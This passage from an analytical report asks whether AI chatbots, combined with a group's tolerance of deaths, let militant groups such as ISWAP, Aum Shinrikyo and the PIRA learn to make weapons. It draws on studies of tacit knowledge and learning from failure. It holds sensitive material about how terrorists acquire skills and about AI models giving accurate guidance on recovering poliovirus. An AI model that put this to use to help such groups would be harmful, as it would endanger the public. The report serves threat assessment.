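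Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also stresses how much knowledge is held by groups rather than by any one person. A team that works together for years comes to know more than its members do individually, and most of that shared knowledge disappears when they separate. An organisation's working habits can help or hinder learning, and those of covert programmes tend to hinder it because secrecy keeps people apart. This supports the argument Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) had made in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, based on the American and Soviet programmes, that gathering the right information and expertise does not guarantee success.

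Kathleen Vogel's best example of tacit knowledge comes from civilian research. In 2002, American virologists made a synthetic poliovirus and published their work, which alarmed people who worried that terrorists might do the same. In *The Need for Greater Multidisciplinary, Sociotechnical Analysis*, Vogel found that one preparation had delayed the virologists until they learned to judge from its appearance and other cues when it was ready. Others who lacked this skill failed to repeat the experiment, even with the written protocol and free access to the materials.

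Vogel blames bad forecasts on a "revolution" model of biotechnology, in which forecasters count published information and equipment for sale and conclude that the danger is growing fast. She prefers an "evolution" model, based on decades of case studies in which new biotechnologies typically took 35 years to become useful. In *AI and bio threat assessments*, she calls the use of AI for biological weapons a possible concern that "remains distant". She gives little argument for that judgement there, since most of the article is about using AI to detect weapons programmes.

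The barrier can also fall without anyone becoming more skilled. Dennis describes how a now routine method for copying DNA once depended on having a technician with "golden hands" in each laboratory. Manufacturers then built much of that skill into a machine, so a newcomer now only has to learn to use the machine. Small drones have changed in the same way and now keep themselves level. Former ISWAP members credit a chatbot with their progress on drones, but some of that progress may have come from manufacturers making drones easier to fly.

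The weapons programmes also had a harder task than most armed groups, because states wanted reliable weapons in quantity. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that their research doesn't rule out a crude nuclear device made fairly quickly by people prepared to take short cuts. A barrier that delayed the Soviet Union for years might matter little to a group with a simple task and low standards.

### Techne, metis and the trouble with manuals

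Michael Kenney studied people much more like ISWAP's fighters, and he found the Greek distinction between *techne* and *metis* more useful for describing their knowledge than the one between tacit and explicit. *Techne* is abstract technical knowledge that a manual or an instructor can set out in steps, and it is the same everywhere. *Metis* is practical, cunning knowledge that people acquire by doing something in a particular place. *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy* (Kenney 2008) draws on interviews with 57 people in Britain and 31 in Spain and its enclave of Ceuta, including police officers, researchers, Islamic activists and a few active or former militants.

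A manual can teach techne only if it is right. An explosives expert who went through several online manuals with Kenney told him that for every recipe that worked, four or five were rubbish. A novice could not have told which ones worked without expertise that would have made the manual largely unnecessary. Kenney admits that the sample was small. He also mentions attackers in Casablanca and Cairo who reportedly built bombs from downloaded instructions, though these seem to have been of limited quality, and it is unclear whether the builders had practised first.

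A shorter article on the same research from the National Institute of Justice (2010) illustrates metis with the attacks of 11 September 2001. Two of the hijackers were veterans who had trained in Afghanistan and fought in Bosnia, and al-Qaeda originally planned for them to be pilots. They struggled to rent a flat in California, let alone learn English and finish flight training. The men who replaced them had lived in Germany for years and already knew how to get by in the West.

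A chatbot could have helped with the flat and the English. Much of what Kenney calls metis is local know-how that thousands of residents could have explained if asked, which makes it relational tacit knowledge in Collins's terms. Kenney argued that militants could not get metis from online material. Chatbots have weakened that argument for local know-how, but less so for manual skill, which still takes practice.

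Practice is also risky for militants in Europe because the police may notice. The article describes trainers who let students fire their weapons or detonate their bombs only on the last day, so the students leave with little practice. ISWAP did not have this problem on its own territory. Its advantage over a cell in London may therefore have been the freedom to practise in the open for weeks, and its willingness to lose riders may have added less than the death toll suggests.

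### The case that the barrier is overstated

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a 2025 paper for RAND, Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey argue that safety assessments have relied far too much on the assumption that people need tacit knowledge to make biological weapons. They want evaluators to stop presuming this.

*Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a commentary on the paper, explains that under the paper's definition, knowledge stops being tacit once someone has put it into words. The paper then breaks the supposed barrier into separate capabilities, such as acquiring materials or performing a technical procedure, and argues that a model could put guidance on each into words.

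Brent and McKelvey's main human example is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian ultranationalist who built a bomb in 2011. He had no formal scientific training and learned largely from the internet. His notes show that he often had to choose between alternatives, adapt to what he could get and work out why something had gone wrong. They say his work was easily more complex than the laboratory handling of animal viruses. They also cite earlier efforts to document how scientists make viruses as a sign that such work can be written down.

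In a preprint, Brent and McKelvey describe long dialogues they held with three AI models from 2024 about recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA. They judged the guidance accurate, and add that existing benchmarks overlook how AI can help people who are already skilled, as well as beginners.

Harvard's Belfer Center similarly says that language models lower barriers for inexperienced people partly by substituting for "previously tacit knowledge". The 80,000 Hours podcast titled part of its interview with the biosecurity researcher Richard Moulange "The end of the 'tacit knowledge' barrier".

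Ben Ouagrham-Gormley objects to this kind of definition, though she does not name Brent and McKelvey. She accepts that people can put some tacit knowledge into words, but says that analysts who define all of it as a set of laboratory tips leave out the rest. Some personal skill is unconscious, so the expert can't describe it and may not know that it matters. Even perfect instructions need adapting to local conditions, and a user without a grounding in the field can't tell when the model has made a mistake. In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera makes the related point that people get muscle memory and sense memory from hands-on mentorship, not from reading.

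Part of this dispute is about the word "tacit". Collins would agree with Brent and McKelvey that people can make relational knowledge explicit, and he doesn't find it puzzling that knowledge can be tacit one day and explicit the next. The remaining disagreement is about whether the part that can be put into words is enough for someone to succeed. Accurate dialogues can't settle that, because nobody in them had to do the work. In Vogel's example, which also involved poliovirus, people failed even with an accurate protocol. Trials that put novices in a laboratory with a chatbot are a better test than either the dialogues or Vogel's example.

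Breivik's case is better evidence that trial and error works than that AI advice would help. It shows that he acquired enough tacit knowledge without a teacher, by persisting and correcting his mistakes, not that he could do without it. This is the slow route that MacKenzie and Spinardi describe. He is also one man who succeeded, and an unknown number of others may have tried something similar and given up or been caught.

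His case complicates the claim about casualty tolerance in two ways. He did it without a chatbot, so a determined amateur could already do more without one than many people assumed, which makes premise 5 harder to satisfy. He also lost no one while practicing, which is another reason to doubt that ISWAP had to lose eighteen people to gain the knowledge.

### What changes when the advice can answer back

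A manual is fixed once it is written, so the writer has to guess in advance what readers won't know. Wrong guesses, a problem called mismatched salience, leave gaps that the reader can't fill. If an attempt fails for a reason the writer didn't foresee, the manual is of no further help.

A chatbot can respond when a learner reports a failure. It can ask which motorcycle the rider used and how fast he was going, and change its advice when the answer is unexpected. This makes it much better than a manual at conveying relational knowledge, because the learner no longer depends on one author's guess about what to include.

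Suppose a jump keeps failing and $n$ things might be wrong, all equally likely. A group that tries one remedy at a time will fail $(n-1)/2$ more times on average before it finds the right one. With a manual that doesn't help, $n$ might be 20, which means 9.5 more failures. If the chatbot can cut the list to five, the average falls to two. An instructor who can see the fault gets it right at once. If half of all failed jumps kill the rider, about five riders would die during the search with the manual, one with the chatbot and none with the instructor.

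In this example the chatbot saves four lives compared with a manual, as the ISWAP commander who praised AI's accuracy might expect. But the group still has to accept a death to learn what an instructor would have told it without one, as the claim about casualty tolerance says.

The example assumes that the chatbot's list includes the true cause. If it doesn't, the group tries five wrong remedies, loses two or three more riders and is hardly any closer to an answer. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's objection that novices can't judge advice by reading it has most force here. She is right, but novices can sometimes judge advice by trying it. A wrong answer wastes only an afternoon if the attempt is quick and harmless, but if an attempt can kill, only a group that tolerates deaths can keep checking advice this way.

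The user also has to describe the failure, and a novice may not know which details matter. A friend at the skate park can see that the skater's back foot is in the wrong place, even if the skater would never think to mention it. A chatbot can ask about the foot, and a photograph or video may help, but someone still has to know what to film. Mismatched saliences can therefore run in the other direction too, because a chatbot that has the answer may not give it if the learner leaves out a fact it needs.

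ISWAP's arrangements probably made this worse for the riders. Ordinary fighters could not consult the chatbot themselves, so a rider, or a witness if the rider had died, had to describe a failed jump to a commander or a member of the AI unit, who then typed it in. Either person could leave out a detail without knowing it mattered. The bomb-makers who worked with a laptop beside them could tell the chatbot what they had just seen and ask again, so they were better placed to learn from it than the riders were.

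## When repeated failure teaches and when it does not

Premise 2 is that practice reveals what is wrong or missing in the advice. That depends on the task as well as the group. A beginner with a digital camera sees at once that a picture is too dark, changes a setting and tries again. With a film camera, the beginner may take 36 pictures before seeing any of them. If they all come out blank, the camera may be broken, or the beginner may have loaded the film badly or spoiled it in the darkroom.

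People learn most from a failure when they can see it soon and trace it to a cause. They also need to be able to try again, and someone who can say what happened has to survive. The film photographer can see the failure, buy another roll and describe every step, but still doesn't know what to change.

A motorcycle jump gives good feedback in most of these respects. Everyone watching can see within seconds that a rider has landed short, and the ditch will still be there for the next attempt. But they may have to guess whether he was too slow or badly balanced, especially if the crash killed him.

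Repeated failure teaches less when the work is long and has many steps. A gardener with a poor harvest in September may have bought bad seed in March or watered too little in July, and can't try again until spring. A step can also go wrong without any sign, so people carry on working with something they have already ruined. Being willing to lose people doesn't help much, because it allows more attempts but doesn't make the result appear sooner or show which step went wrong.

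More attempts in less time aren't always better either. *Take Your Time?* (Desai and Madsen, 2022) found that organisations launching satellites between 1957 and 2017 generally learned more when they repeated launches quickly, but did better to slow down when the work was new or complex, or after a recent failure. A group learning an unfamiliar skill through fatal accidents would probably learn less from each one if it sent the next man straight away.

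### Rockets and operating theatres

The same two researchers had already studied rocket launches to find out whether organisations learn more from success or from failure. *Making the Most of Failure*, in strategy+business, reports that they examined more than 4,600 launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed. Organisations that had failed before were less likely to fail later. After a year, they retained an estimated 89% of what they had learned from failures, but only 34% of what they had learned from successes. *Failing to Learn?* (Madsen and Desai, 2010) also found that the size of a failure and the organisation's earlier experience affected how much it learned.

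Rocket launches are a favourable case for learning from failure. University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) points out that launch failures are hard to conceal. Launch organisations also have engineers and instrument recordings to help them find the cause, while most armed groups have neither.

NASA missed a warning in 2002, when a piece of insulation broke off the space shuttle Atlantis during launch. The mission succeeded, and NASA investigated very little. When the same thing happened to Columbia the following year, seven astronauts died. Investigators then went through 30,000 documents, held more than 200 interviews and recommended 29 changes.

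This comparison complicates the claim about casualty tolerance. NASA investigated Columbia so thoroughly in large part because it could not accept the deaths. A group that regards deaths in training as normal might have more failures to learn from but learn less from each, because it might treat each death as NASA treated the Atlantis launch and go on to the next attempt without asking many questions.

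The statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* criticises a standard method in this field, which predicts the next result from running totals of past successes and failures, and lists Madsen and Desai's study among those that use it. The paper tested the method on random data in which each attempt had a 1% chance of failure and no learning took place. Across 1,000 such data sets, the method produced statistically significant effects far more often than the expected 5% of the time.

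This is partly because, between one failure and the next, successes always accumulate until a failure ends the run. That pattern makes it look as if success causes complacency and failure brings improvement. The critique did not reanalyse the launch data, and the launch study's controls may have reduced the problem. But the figures of 89% and 34% are too uncertain to apply to other organisations.

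A safer method looks only at the last few results. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* applied this method to more than 111,000 liver transplants in the United States and found no direct evidence of learning. If a patient died within a day of surgery, the next patient at the same centre was, if anything, more likely to die too, by about 0.7 percentage points from a base of roughly 1%.

A death in surgery is visible and comes soon, and the hospital will operate again, but the cause is often unclear because the patient may simply have been very ill. That could be why the hospitals learned so little from one death, although two deaths in a row may also share a cause, such as a short-staffed week.

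Surgeons may find it easier to learn from other people's failures than from their own. *Learning from My Success and from Others' Failure* covers 71 heart surgeons who carried out more than 6,500 procedures with a new technology. They learned more from their own successes than failures, but more from their colleagues' failures than successes. Perhaps people blame bad luck for their own failures and bad technique for other people's. The study also used running totals, so its results need the same caution. If the pattern is real, it makes training like ISWAP's look less wasteful, because only onlookers can learn from a fatal fall.

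There may also be a limit to how much failure a person can learn from. Sunkee Lee and colleagues followed more than 300 heart surgeons in California and found that the surgeons learned from their own failures only up to a point, according to Carnegie Mellon University. Surgeons with a higher perceived ability to learn kept improving for longer.

People who survive a failure may also keep quiet about it. The management researcher Amy Edmondson, whom the critique quotes, asked executives how many failures in their organisations deserved blame. They usually said 2% to 5%, but admitted that their organisations treated 70% to 90% as blameworthy. As a result, many failures go unreported. A mechanic who expects to be beaten for tuning a motorcycle badly has an even stronger reason to hide the mistake by blaming the rider who died.

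### Knowing enough to use a failure

An organisation's *absorptive capacity* is its ability to recognise the value of new outside information, take it in and apply it. Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, argue that this ability depends largely on what the organisation already knows. They were writing about companies, but they begin with individuals, who remember new facts more easily when they can connect them with something familiar. In an experiment the paper cites, students who knew the programming language Pascal learned another, LISP, much more effectively than students who had never programmed.

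Cohen and Levinthal think that solving problems takes the same kind of background knowledge as learning, and interpreting a failure is a kind of problem-solving. A mechanic who hears the engine falter before a jump may know at once why the rider landed short, while someone who knows nothing about engines would hear only a noise. Advice and feedback are therefore more useful to people who already have relevant knowledge, and a group without any could get plenty of both and still make little progress.

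A brief introduction doesn't provide that background. Cohen and Levinthal cite the psychologist Harry Harlow, whose work implied that problem-solving skill builds up over many practice trials, and that little carries over to the next set of problems if practice stops too early. This partly supports the claim about casualty tolerance, because a group's own failures can supply the background it lacks. Companies that do their own research are better at using other people's. Similarly, if enough of the people who failed are still alive, a group that has spent weeks failing may understand a chatbot's answer that it couldn't understand at the start.

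ISWAP's AI unit resembles what Cohen and Levinthal call a gatekeeper, someone who follows outside developments and translates them for the rest of the organisation. They warn that a few gatekeepers may not be enough, because the other members need some background to understand the translation. A chatbot can do part of the translating by explaining a point in simpler words as often as someone asks, but it is less help to people who don't know what to ask.

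Even experts sometimes repeat mistakes that others have already documented. SpaceX's Falcon 1 reached orbit only after three failures, and The Space Review's *All things old are new again* notes that some of the causes resembled those of launch failures decades earlier. An adviser who knew about the earlier failures might have saved SpaceX a rocket. AI can most easily replace this kind of trial and error, because someone has already made the mistake and written down the cause.

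### A simple model of repeated attempts

Suppose that every attempt at a task has the same chance of success, $p$, and that no attempt affects any other. The chance that $N$ attempts all fail is $(1-p)^N$, so the chance of at least one success is:

$$P = 1-(1-p)^N$$

Suppose advice raises $p$ from 2% to 10%. These numbers are arbitrary and aren't based on any real task. The last column is the ratio $U$ from the first section, the result with AI divided by the result without it.

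| Attempts | Success without advice | Success with advice | Gain in percentage points | $U$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 10% | 8 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 10% | 41% | 31 | 4.3 |
| 20 | 33% | 88% | 55 | 2.6 |
| 50 | 64% | over 99% | 36 | 1.6 |
| 200 | 98% | almost 100% | under 2 | 1.0 |

The advice adds most for a group that can make about 20 attempts. With one attempt, a group will probably fail with or without the advice, and with hundreds it will probably succeed either way. Casualty tolerance therefore makes advice more valuable up to a point, and less valuable after that. A group that can bear enough failures doesn't need the chatbot to succeed eventually, so the strong version of premise 5 is false for it. The weak version can still be true, because the advice would help the group succeed sooner and with fewer losses.

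The ratio $U$ is highest for a single attempt and falls as the number of attempts rises, so from $U$ alone, advice would seem to matter most to the most cautious groups. The gain in percentage points is a better measure of how many more groups will succeed.

The harder the task, the more attempts count as "middling". If advice raises $p$ from 0.2% to 1%, also a fivefold improvement, the gain is largest at about 200 attempts and is only 14 percentage points at 20. If most failures are fatal, a hard task may require more deaths than any group would accept before the gain reaches its peak.

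### When only the final result is visible

Suppose a task has five steps, each with a 50% chance of going right. If people can see whether each step has worked, and can keep the finished ones, they need two attempts per step on average, or ten in all. If they see only the final result, all five steps have to go right in the same run. The chance of that is $(1/2)^5$, or 1 in 32, so they need 32 full runs on average, or 160 attempts at individual steps.

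Some tasks fall in between. Someone building a house of cards sees every collapse immediately but has to start again from the bottom. If the house takes five steps and each has a 50% chance of success, the builder needs an average of 62 attempts at individual steps to finish. Seeing the failure spares the builder from finishing a spoiled run, but being able to keep the finished steps would reduce the number of attempts further.

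Advice helps more when people can't see the result of each step. If a task has five steps and a chatbot raises the chance of success at each from 50% to 70%, people who can see each result and keep the successful ones need an average of about seven single-step attempts in total, down from ten. People who see only the final result need an average of about six full runs, down from 32.

Premise 2 is therefore plausible for a physical skill such as the jump, but doubtful for long tasks with silent failures. Accepting losses is a poor substitute for expertise there, because each failed run uses a lot of resources and reveals very little. If AI helps a violent group master such a task, the quality of the advice will probably matter much more than the group's willingness to lose people.

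### Where the simple model breaks down

The formula leaves out learning. If the result of one attempt never changes the next, the group is persisting, but it isn't using trial and error as defined here. If a group without advice starts with a 2% chance of success and gains one percentage point after every failure, its chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is 92%. That is slightly higher than the 88% chance for a group that has the advice but learns nothing.

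Real records show a mixture of luck and learning. *Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2019) covers 776,721 grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health, the careers of 253,579 people involved in start-ups, and a database of terrorist attacks. The last attempt before a success was better on average than the first, which luck alone would not explain, though for start-ups the difference was small enough that it could have been chance. Long losing streaks were also more common than they would be if everyone learned steadily from failure.

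To explain this, they treat each attempt as a set of parts, such as the budget and the data plan in a grant application. For each part, people either reuse the best version from their last $k$ attempts or make a new one. The chance that they make a new one is:

$$p_{\text{new}} = (1-x^*)^{\alpha}$$

Here $x^*$ is the quality of the best version they remember, from 0 to 1, and a lower $\alpha$ means they are more likely to replace good work. If $x^*$ is 0.9 and $\alpha$ is 0.5, they start that part over about 32% of the time.

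In this model, people keep improving only if $k$ is greater than $1/\alpha$, which is 2 in the example. With a shorter memory, they lose good versions soon after finding them. But someone who draws on the last three attempts improves as fast in the long run as someone who draws on all of them. A group can therefore forget most of its failures without slowing its long-run progress, but losing the only mechanic who knows how the last three motorcycles were set up would set it back.

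Persistence alone didn't separate people who eventually succeeded from those who never did. Yin and colleagues found that the two groups were of broadly similar size and had failed about as many times. Those who succeeded made their attempts closer and closer together, and the others did not. In their model, the unsuccessful people worked just as hard but kept changing things that were already good. The model leaves out forgetting and learning from other people, which both matter a great deal when failure can kill the learner.

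Learning doesn't always require understanding. In *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024) asked people to make a wheel roll down a track faster by moving four weights on its spokes. Participants worked in chains of five, and each had five tries before passing two settings and a short written theory to the next person. By the fourth person, the wheels were close to their maximum speed.

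Researchers who ran an earlier version of the experiment in Lille concluded that people could improve the wheel without understanding it any better. Högberg and colleagues dispute this, because the written theories in their own chains did improve from the first person to the fourth. Whoever is right, the chains improved the wheel a lot by keeping what worked. They also had nearly ideal feedback, since they got an exact time after every run, and no one was in danger.

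In the Lille study, mistaken or partial theories passed down the chain could limit what the next person tried. Wrong advice from a chatbot could do the same. If it lowers $p$ from 2% to 1%, the chance of success in 20 attempts falls from 33% to 18%. The group's chances fall further if the advice contains an error that makes success impossible and nobody questions it. Every attempt then fails for the same reason, and 200 attempts are no better than one. The formula doesn't cover this case because it treats attempts as independent.

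It also gives the chance of succeeding once, and a group that has succeeded once may still be far from able to do so reliably. If $p$ is still 10% after a group succeeds on its twentieth attempt, the twenty-first has a 90% chance of failing. To become reliable, the group would have to work out what it did differently when it succeeded. If it was only lucky, it may copy the wrong thing.

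## How militant groups have learned

A group's ability to repeat a success depends on its organisational learning. In *Aptitude for Destruction* (2005), Brian Jackson and colleagues at RAND examined how five violent groups acquired, interpreted, distributed and stored knowledge, and where they failed.

### Four places where learning can fail

Militant groups learn by watching other groups, hiring experts, buying equipment, reading and practising. Watching other groups is easy but shows only what they achieved, not how. The Provisional IRA (PIRA), the main republican armed group in the Northern Ireland conflict, had few contacts in the arms trade, so it had to learn to make weapons it couldn't buy. It reportedly began making mortars with the help of military reference books, and its early mortars often missed, failed to explode or killed the people firing them.

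Someone then has to interpret what happened. Jemaah Islamiyah, a jihadist group in South-East Asia, used 38 bombs in its attacks on Christmas Eve 2000, and almost half of them failed to go off. The group reviewed its operations afterwards, and its later bombings were much more reliable. Reviews work only if people will admit mistakes. PIRA's leaders reportedly made this easier because they were more likely to justify a unit's failed experiment than to punish it.

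A lesson also has to reach someone who can act on it. PIRA members who fired a mortar could immediately improve how they used it, but only the engineers could fix a design fault, so somebody had to tell them about it. But the more widely a group spreads its knowledge, the more chances the police have to intercept it. Patrizio Peci, a leader of the Red Brigades, an Italian left-wing group, recalled that when there were few of them, they discussed every mistake that had led to an arrest. As the group grew and split into compartments, these discussions became rarer and people did more or less what they wanted.

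Groups store lessons in members' memories, in manuals, and in their routines and structure. New groups rely mostly on memory, so they can lose lessons when members leave or die.

Jackson and colleagues count a change as learning only if it benefits the group. A group that studied its failures carefully and then changed for the worse would not qualify. The definition is reasonable, but it means that "learning" already implies some success.

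### What helped the five groups

The five were PIRA, Jemaah Islamiyah, Aum Shinrikyo, the Lebanese movement Hezbollah, and the radical environmentalists who act in the name of the Earth Liberation Front and the Animal Liberation Front.

Frequent practice helped PIRA and Hezbollah. Both fought long campaigns in familiar places and had many more chances to make small improvements than Jemaah Islamiyah or Aum, which attacked only occasionally. PIRA's South Armagh unit, whose members stayed together for years, was probably its best. It made fewer mistakes and had fewer members arrested than PIRA's other units, and it often introduced new weapons and tactics.

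The South Armagh unit is some evidence against the claim that casualty tolerance can replace expertise, since its members became skilled because they kept surviving. A group that accepts heavy losses gets more attempts, but those losses keep breaking up the units that could have learned from the attempts.

Outside trainers saved groups a lot of time, but they could teach the wrong thing. Iran and Syria gave Hezbollah anti-tank missiles and taught its members to use them as a regular army would, which left small teams exposed to counterattack. Hezbollah had to work out a safer way. The trainers were experts, but none had fought Israel in a small guerrilla team. A chatbot trained mainly on army manuals might give similarly unsuitable advice.

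State sponsors also reduced how much a group had to learn. When Hezbollah's equipment stopped working against Israeli countermeasures, its sponsors sent better equipment, whereas PIRA had to solve similar problems itself.

Jackson and colleagues saw a "break point" between groups that had somewhere safe to experiment and those that didn't. PIRA, Hezbollah and Aum all found or made such a place. A difference among five groups can't establish a general rule, and Aum shows that a safe place isn't enough. But it still matters, because a group that has to move every week can't repeat an exercise until it works.

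PIRA and Hezbollah also concentrated skills in specialist units, as Boko Haram later did with its AI units. Specialists who work together can learn from each other without spreading secrets through the whole organisation, but one raid can remove all of them.

The environmentalists mostly avoided the problem by choosing simple tactics, such as vandalism and arson, and publishing instructions that a newcomer could follow with very little practice. A group that can achieve its aims this way doesn't need to learn anything hard, so it gains nothing from tolerating deaths in training.

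### Aum Shinrikyo: years of attempts and little learning

Besides its sarin attack in Tokyo, Aum Shinrikyo tried repeatedly to make biological weapons and apparently never hurt anyone with them. It had substantial resources. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan and was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological work had studied agricultural and veterinary medicine, then virology at the doctoral level.

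*Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) draws on help from insiders, some of them on death row, to describe the difficulties of the cult's biological and chemical programmes. Philipp Bleek, who worked on the early stages of that research, summarises its biological findings in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. The biological programme most likely failed because the cult never had a dangerous form of either organism it tried to use. Even if it had, its lack of practical skill with bacteria, crude equipment and poor means of spreading the material would probably have made its attacks fail.

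With so many faults in a long task, correcting one would have made no visible difference to the final result. But Aum did have some useful feedback. Mice exposed to one batch showed no ill effects. One member slipped into a production tank and nearly drowned, but did not become ill afterwards. Others accidentally breathed in the material or came into contact with it, also without harm. If it had been as deadly as the cult hoped, some of them should have fallen ill. Aum released large quantities of the material despite this good evidence that it was harmless, which the accidents had provided without killing anyone.

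Aum failed partly because it misinterpreted its unsuccessful attempts. After repeated failures, the cult's leader, Shoko Asahara, concluded that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time. He was almost certainly wrong about the trick, though he had some reason to think the work was a waste of time.

The cult changed some things between attempts, including the organism, but it doesn't seem to have known why the previous attempt had failed, so it had little reason to expect the next change to help. More willingness to lose members would not have solved this, because the accidents had already exposed people to the material and the cult had ignored the result.

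Aum's chemical work got further than its biological work, producing enough sarin to kill and injure people on several occasions. *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, quotes Danzig's explanation that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas people with the right training in chemistry can follow a recipe. In this report's terms, the chemical work depended more on explicit knowledge and the biological work more on tacit knowledge.

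Jackson and colleagues think Aum could have looked for people with the practical skill it lacked. Aum had extensive contacts in Russia, but it apparently meant to teach itself whatever it couldn't learn from the published research it collected. Secrecy also made learning harder. In 1990 police arrested three of the cult's leaders over a land purchase, and the cult wrongly concluded that a raid was coming. It dismantled its chemical and biological facilities and did not restart the biological work until 1992.

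### Islamic State: territory and repetition

Islamic State could practise much more openly. At its height it governed cities in Iraq and Syria, where it had workshops, recruits with technical training and plenty of space to run tests. By the battle for Mosul in 2016 and 2017, its fighters were using small commercial drones to watch their enemies and drop explosives on them.

Drones are unusually good for trial and error. The operator can often see on camera whether an attempt has worked, and can try again soon. If the drone crashes, the group loses a machine but not the operator. Islamic State tolerated enormous losses among its members, but it didn't need to in order to learn to use drones. Its success with them is therefore good evidence for the value of repetition but weak evidence for the value of casualty tolerance.

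Islamic State also had more than a decade of fighting experience when it captured Mosul in 2014. *Understanding and Reducing the Ability of Violent Nonstate Actors to Adapt*, by Vasseur, Serena and colleagues, treats the group and its predecessor, al-Qaeda in Iraq, as one organisation dating from 2003.

Researchers compared 15 armed groups and criminal organisations by counting how many of 46 kinds of change each made in periods of roughly five years. The changes included new alliances, structures, equipment and tactics. Groups made about five changes on average in the period when they emerged and between 15 and 19 in later periods. Boko Haram averaged 31 after it emerged, while the FARC, a Colombian guerrilla movement that lasted more than fifty years, averaged about 9.5.

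Boko Haram's high score is consistent with the former members' description of an organisation that adopted new tools quickly, and it was already high before chatbots existed. The score is weaker evidence of skill, because Vasseur and colleagues did not assess whether the changes helped the groups, and some changes, such as a new alliance, need no practice. The FARC's long life also suggests that a group can survive for decades without changing very often.

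They advise the US Army to limit armed groups' access to military equipment and ability to seize and hold ground. The advice about ground agrees with Jackson and colleagues' conclusion about safe places to experiment.

### Attacks that come faster

If groups learn from experience, their attacks ought to become more frequent, more deadly or both. Several researchers have looked for this in attack records using progress curves, a tool from manufacturing. A factory's progress curve shows how long it takes to make each unit, which often falls as the factory makes more of them.

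Johnson, Carran and colleagues (2011), in *Dynamic Red Queen explains patterns in fatal insurgent attacks*, applied the idea to the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. For each province, they listed the days on which insurgents killed at least one coalition soldier and measured the gaps between those days. They fitted the gaps to this formula:

$$\tau_n = \tau_1 n^{-b}$$

Here $\tau_1$ is the gap between the first two fatal days, $\tau_n$ is the $n$th gap, and $b$ is how quickly the gaps shrink. If the first gap is 100 days and $b$ is 0.5, the fourth gap is 50 days, the 25th is 20 days and the 100th is 10 days. If $b$ is zero, the gaps stay at 100 days, and if it is negative, they get longer.

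The values of $b$ for different provinces were scattered around 0.5. Provinces that started with long gaps tended to speed up more. Chance could explain some of this, because a province whose early gaps happen to be unusually long will seem to speed up even if nothing has changed.

Johnson and colleagues explain the curves as a race between insurgents who adapt and an army that tries to catch up. In their model, the insurgents' lead moves one step up or down after each fatal day, with equal probability. After $n$ fatal days, the lead's typical distance from its starting point is proportional to $\sqrt{n}$. If the rate of fatal days is proportional to the lead, the gaps between fatal days shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, which gives a $b$ of 0.5.

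This is elegant, but it isn't evidence of learning because, as Johnson and colleagues themselves point out, the mathematics is the same whether the insurgents get ahead through clever tactics or good luck. A version in *Science*, *Pattern in escalations in insurgent and terrorist activity*, extended the analysis to terrorist groups around the world.

*The Red Queen Goes to War* (2011), a post on the political science blog The Monkey Cage, objects that the data cover a tiny part of the fighting. The *Science* paper included about 440 fatal bomb attacks in Afghanistan, or about 2% of the at least 21,000 bombs that exploded or that troops found. The figure for Iraq was about 1.4%. Johnson and colleagues left out non-fatal attacks because they happened almost every day and so had no gaps to measure. But this also excluded most of the failures, which one would most want to see in a study of learning.

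### Growth can look like learning

*The developmental dynamics of terrorist organizations* (Clauset and Gleditsch, 2009) used a broader record of 910 groups between 1968 and 2008. The median wait for the next attack was 124 days after a group's first attack, 35 days after its 12th, and 21 days after its 25th. The best fit for $b$, which the paper calls $\beta$, was about 1.0, so a group's tenth gap between attacks would typically be about a tenth as long as its first.

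They think groups attack more often mainly because they grow. Attacks bring publicity, which attracts recruits, who form new cells that plan attacks at the same time as the old ones. If one cell attacks every 120 days, four such cells together will attack every 30 days on average, even if none of them has improved. In a smaller sample of 80 groups with size estimates, the larger groups did have shorter gaps between attacks.

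Clauset and Gleditsch also argue that if learning mattered much, $\beta$ should be greater than 1, because a group's members would be getting faster as well as more numerous. That holds only if each attack brings in about the same number of new fighters. If recruitment slows as a group gets older, growth alone would produce a $\beta$ below 1, and learning could bring it back up to 1. Growth probably explains most of the effect, as they argue, but learning could still contribute a fair amount.

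Attacks showed no sign of becoming deadlier as groups gained experience. A group's first deadly attack killed 6.7 people on average, while deadly attacks by groups with more than 100 previous attacks killed 5.1. The correlation between experience and deaths per attack was close to zero. Experienced groups kill more people in total because they attack more often.

This counts against the idea that practice steadily turns amateurs into experts, but less than it may seem to, because the averages only cover attacks that killed someone. A group that goes from failing nine times in ten to once in ten has learned a great deal, but its average for deadly attacks may not change. Jemaah Islamiyah improved in this way after its failed bombs. Groups may also choose smaller targets as they get older, or face better defences.

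Attacks may also speed up because the opponent has weakened. When an army withdraws from the countryside or loses the help of local people, attacks become easier even if the insurgents have learned nothing. The reverse happened in Iraq, where the gaps between fatal days began to lengthen around the time the United States sent more troops in 2007, although the insurgents presumably still had the skills they had learned.

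*Quantitative patterns in drone wars* (2014) found similar power-law patterns in the timing of a state's drone strikes. It linked the frequency of strikes to funding and units as well as experience, so a government can strike more often just by buying more drones.

A militant group's results can improve because it learned, because it grew or because its opponent weakened. To tell these apart, researchers would need to know how many people took part in each attempt, how often attempts failed and what the defenders were doing at the time. Without that information, they can't tell from a progress curve how much the group learned, if it learned anything.

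### The groups that left no record

Most of this evidence comes from groups that lasted. In *Aptitude for Destruction Volume II*, Jackson, Baker and colleagues (2005) chose their five groups because each had a reputation for innovation. Vasseur and colleagues began with 135 groups and kept 15, all of which had survived at least ten years, and they advise caution in applying their results to new groups.

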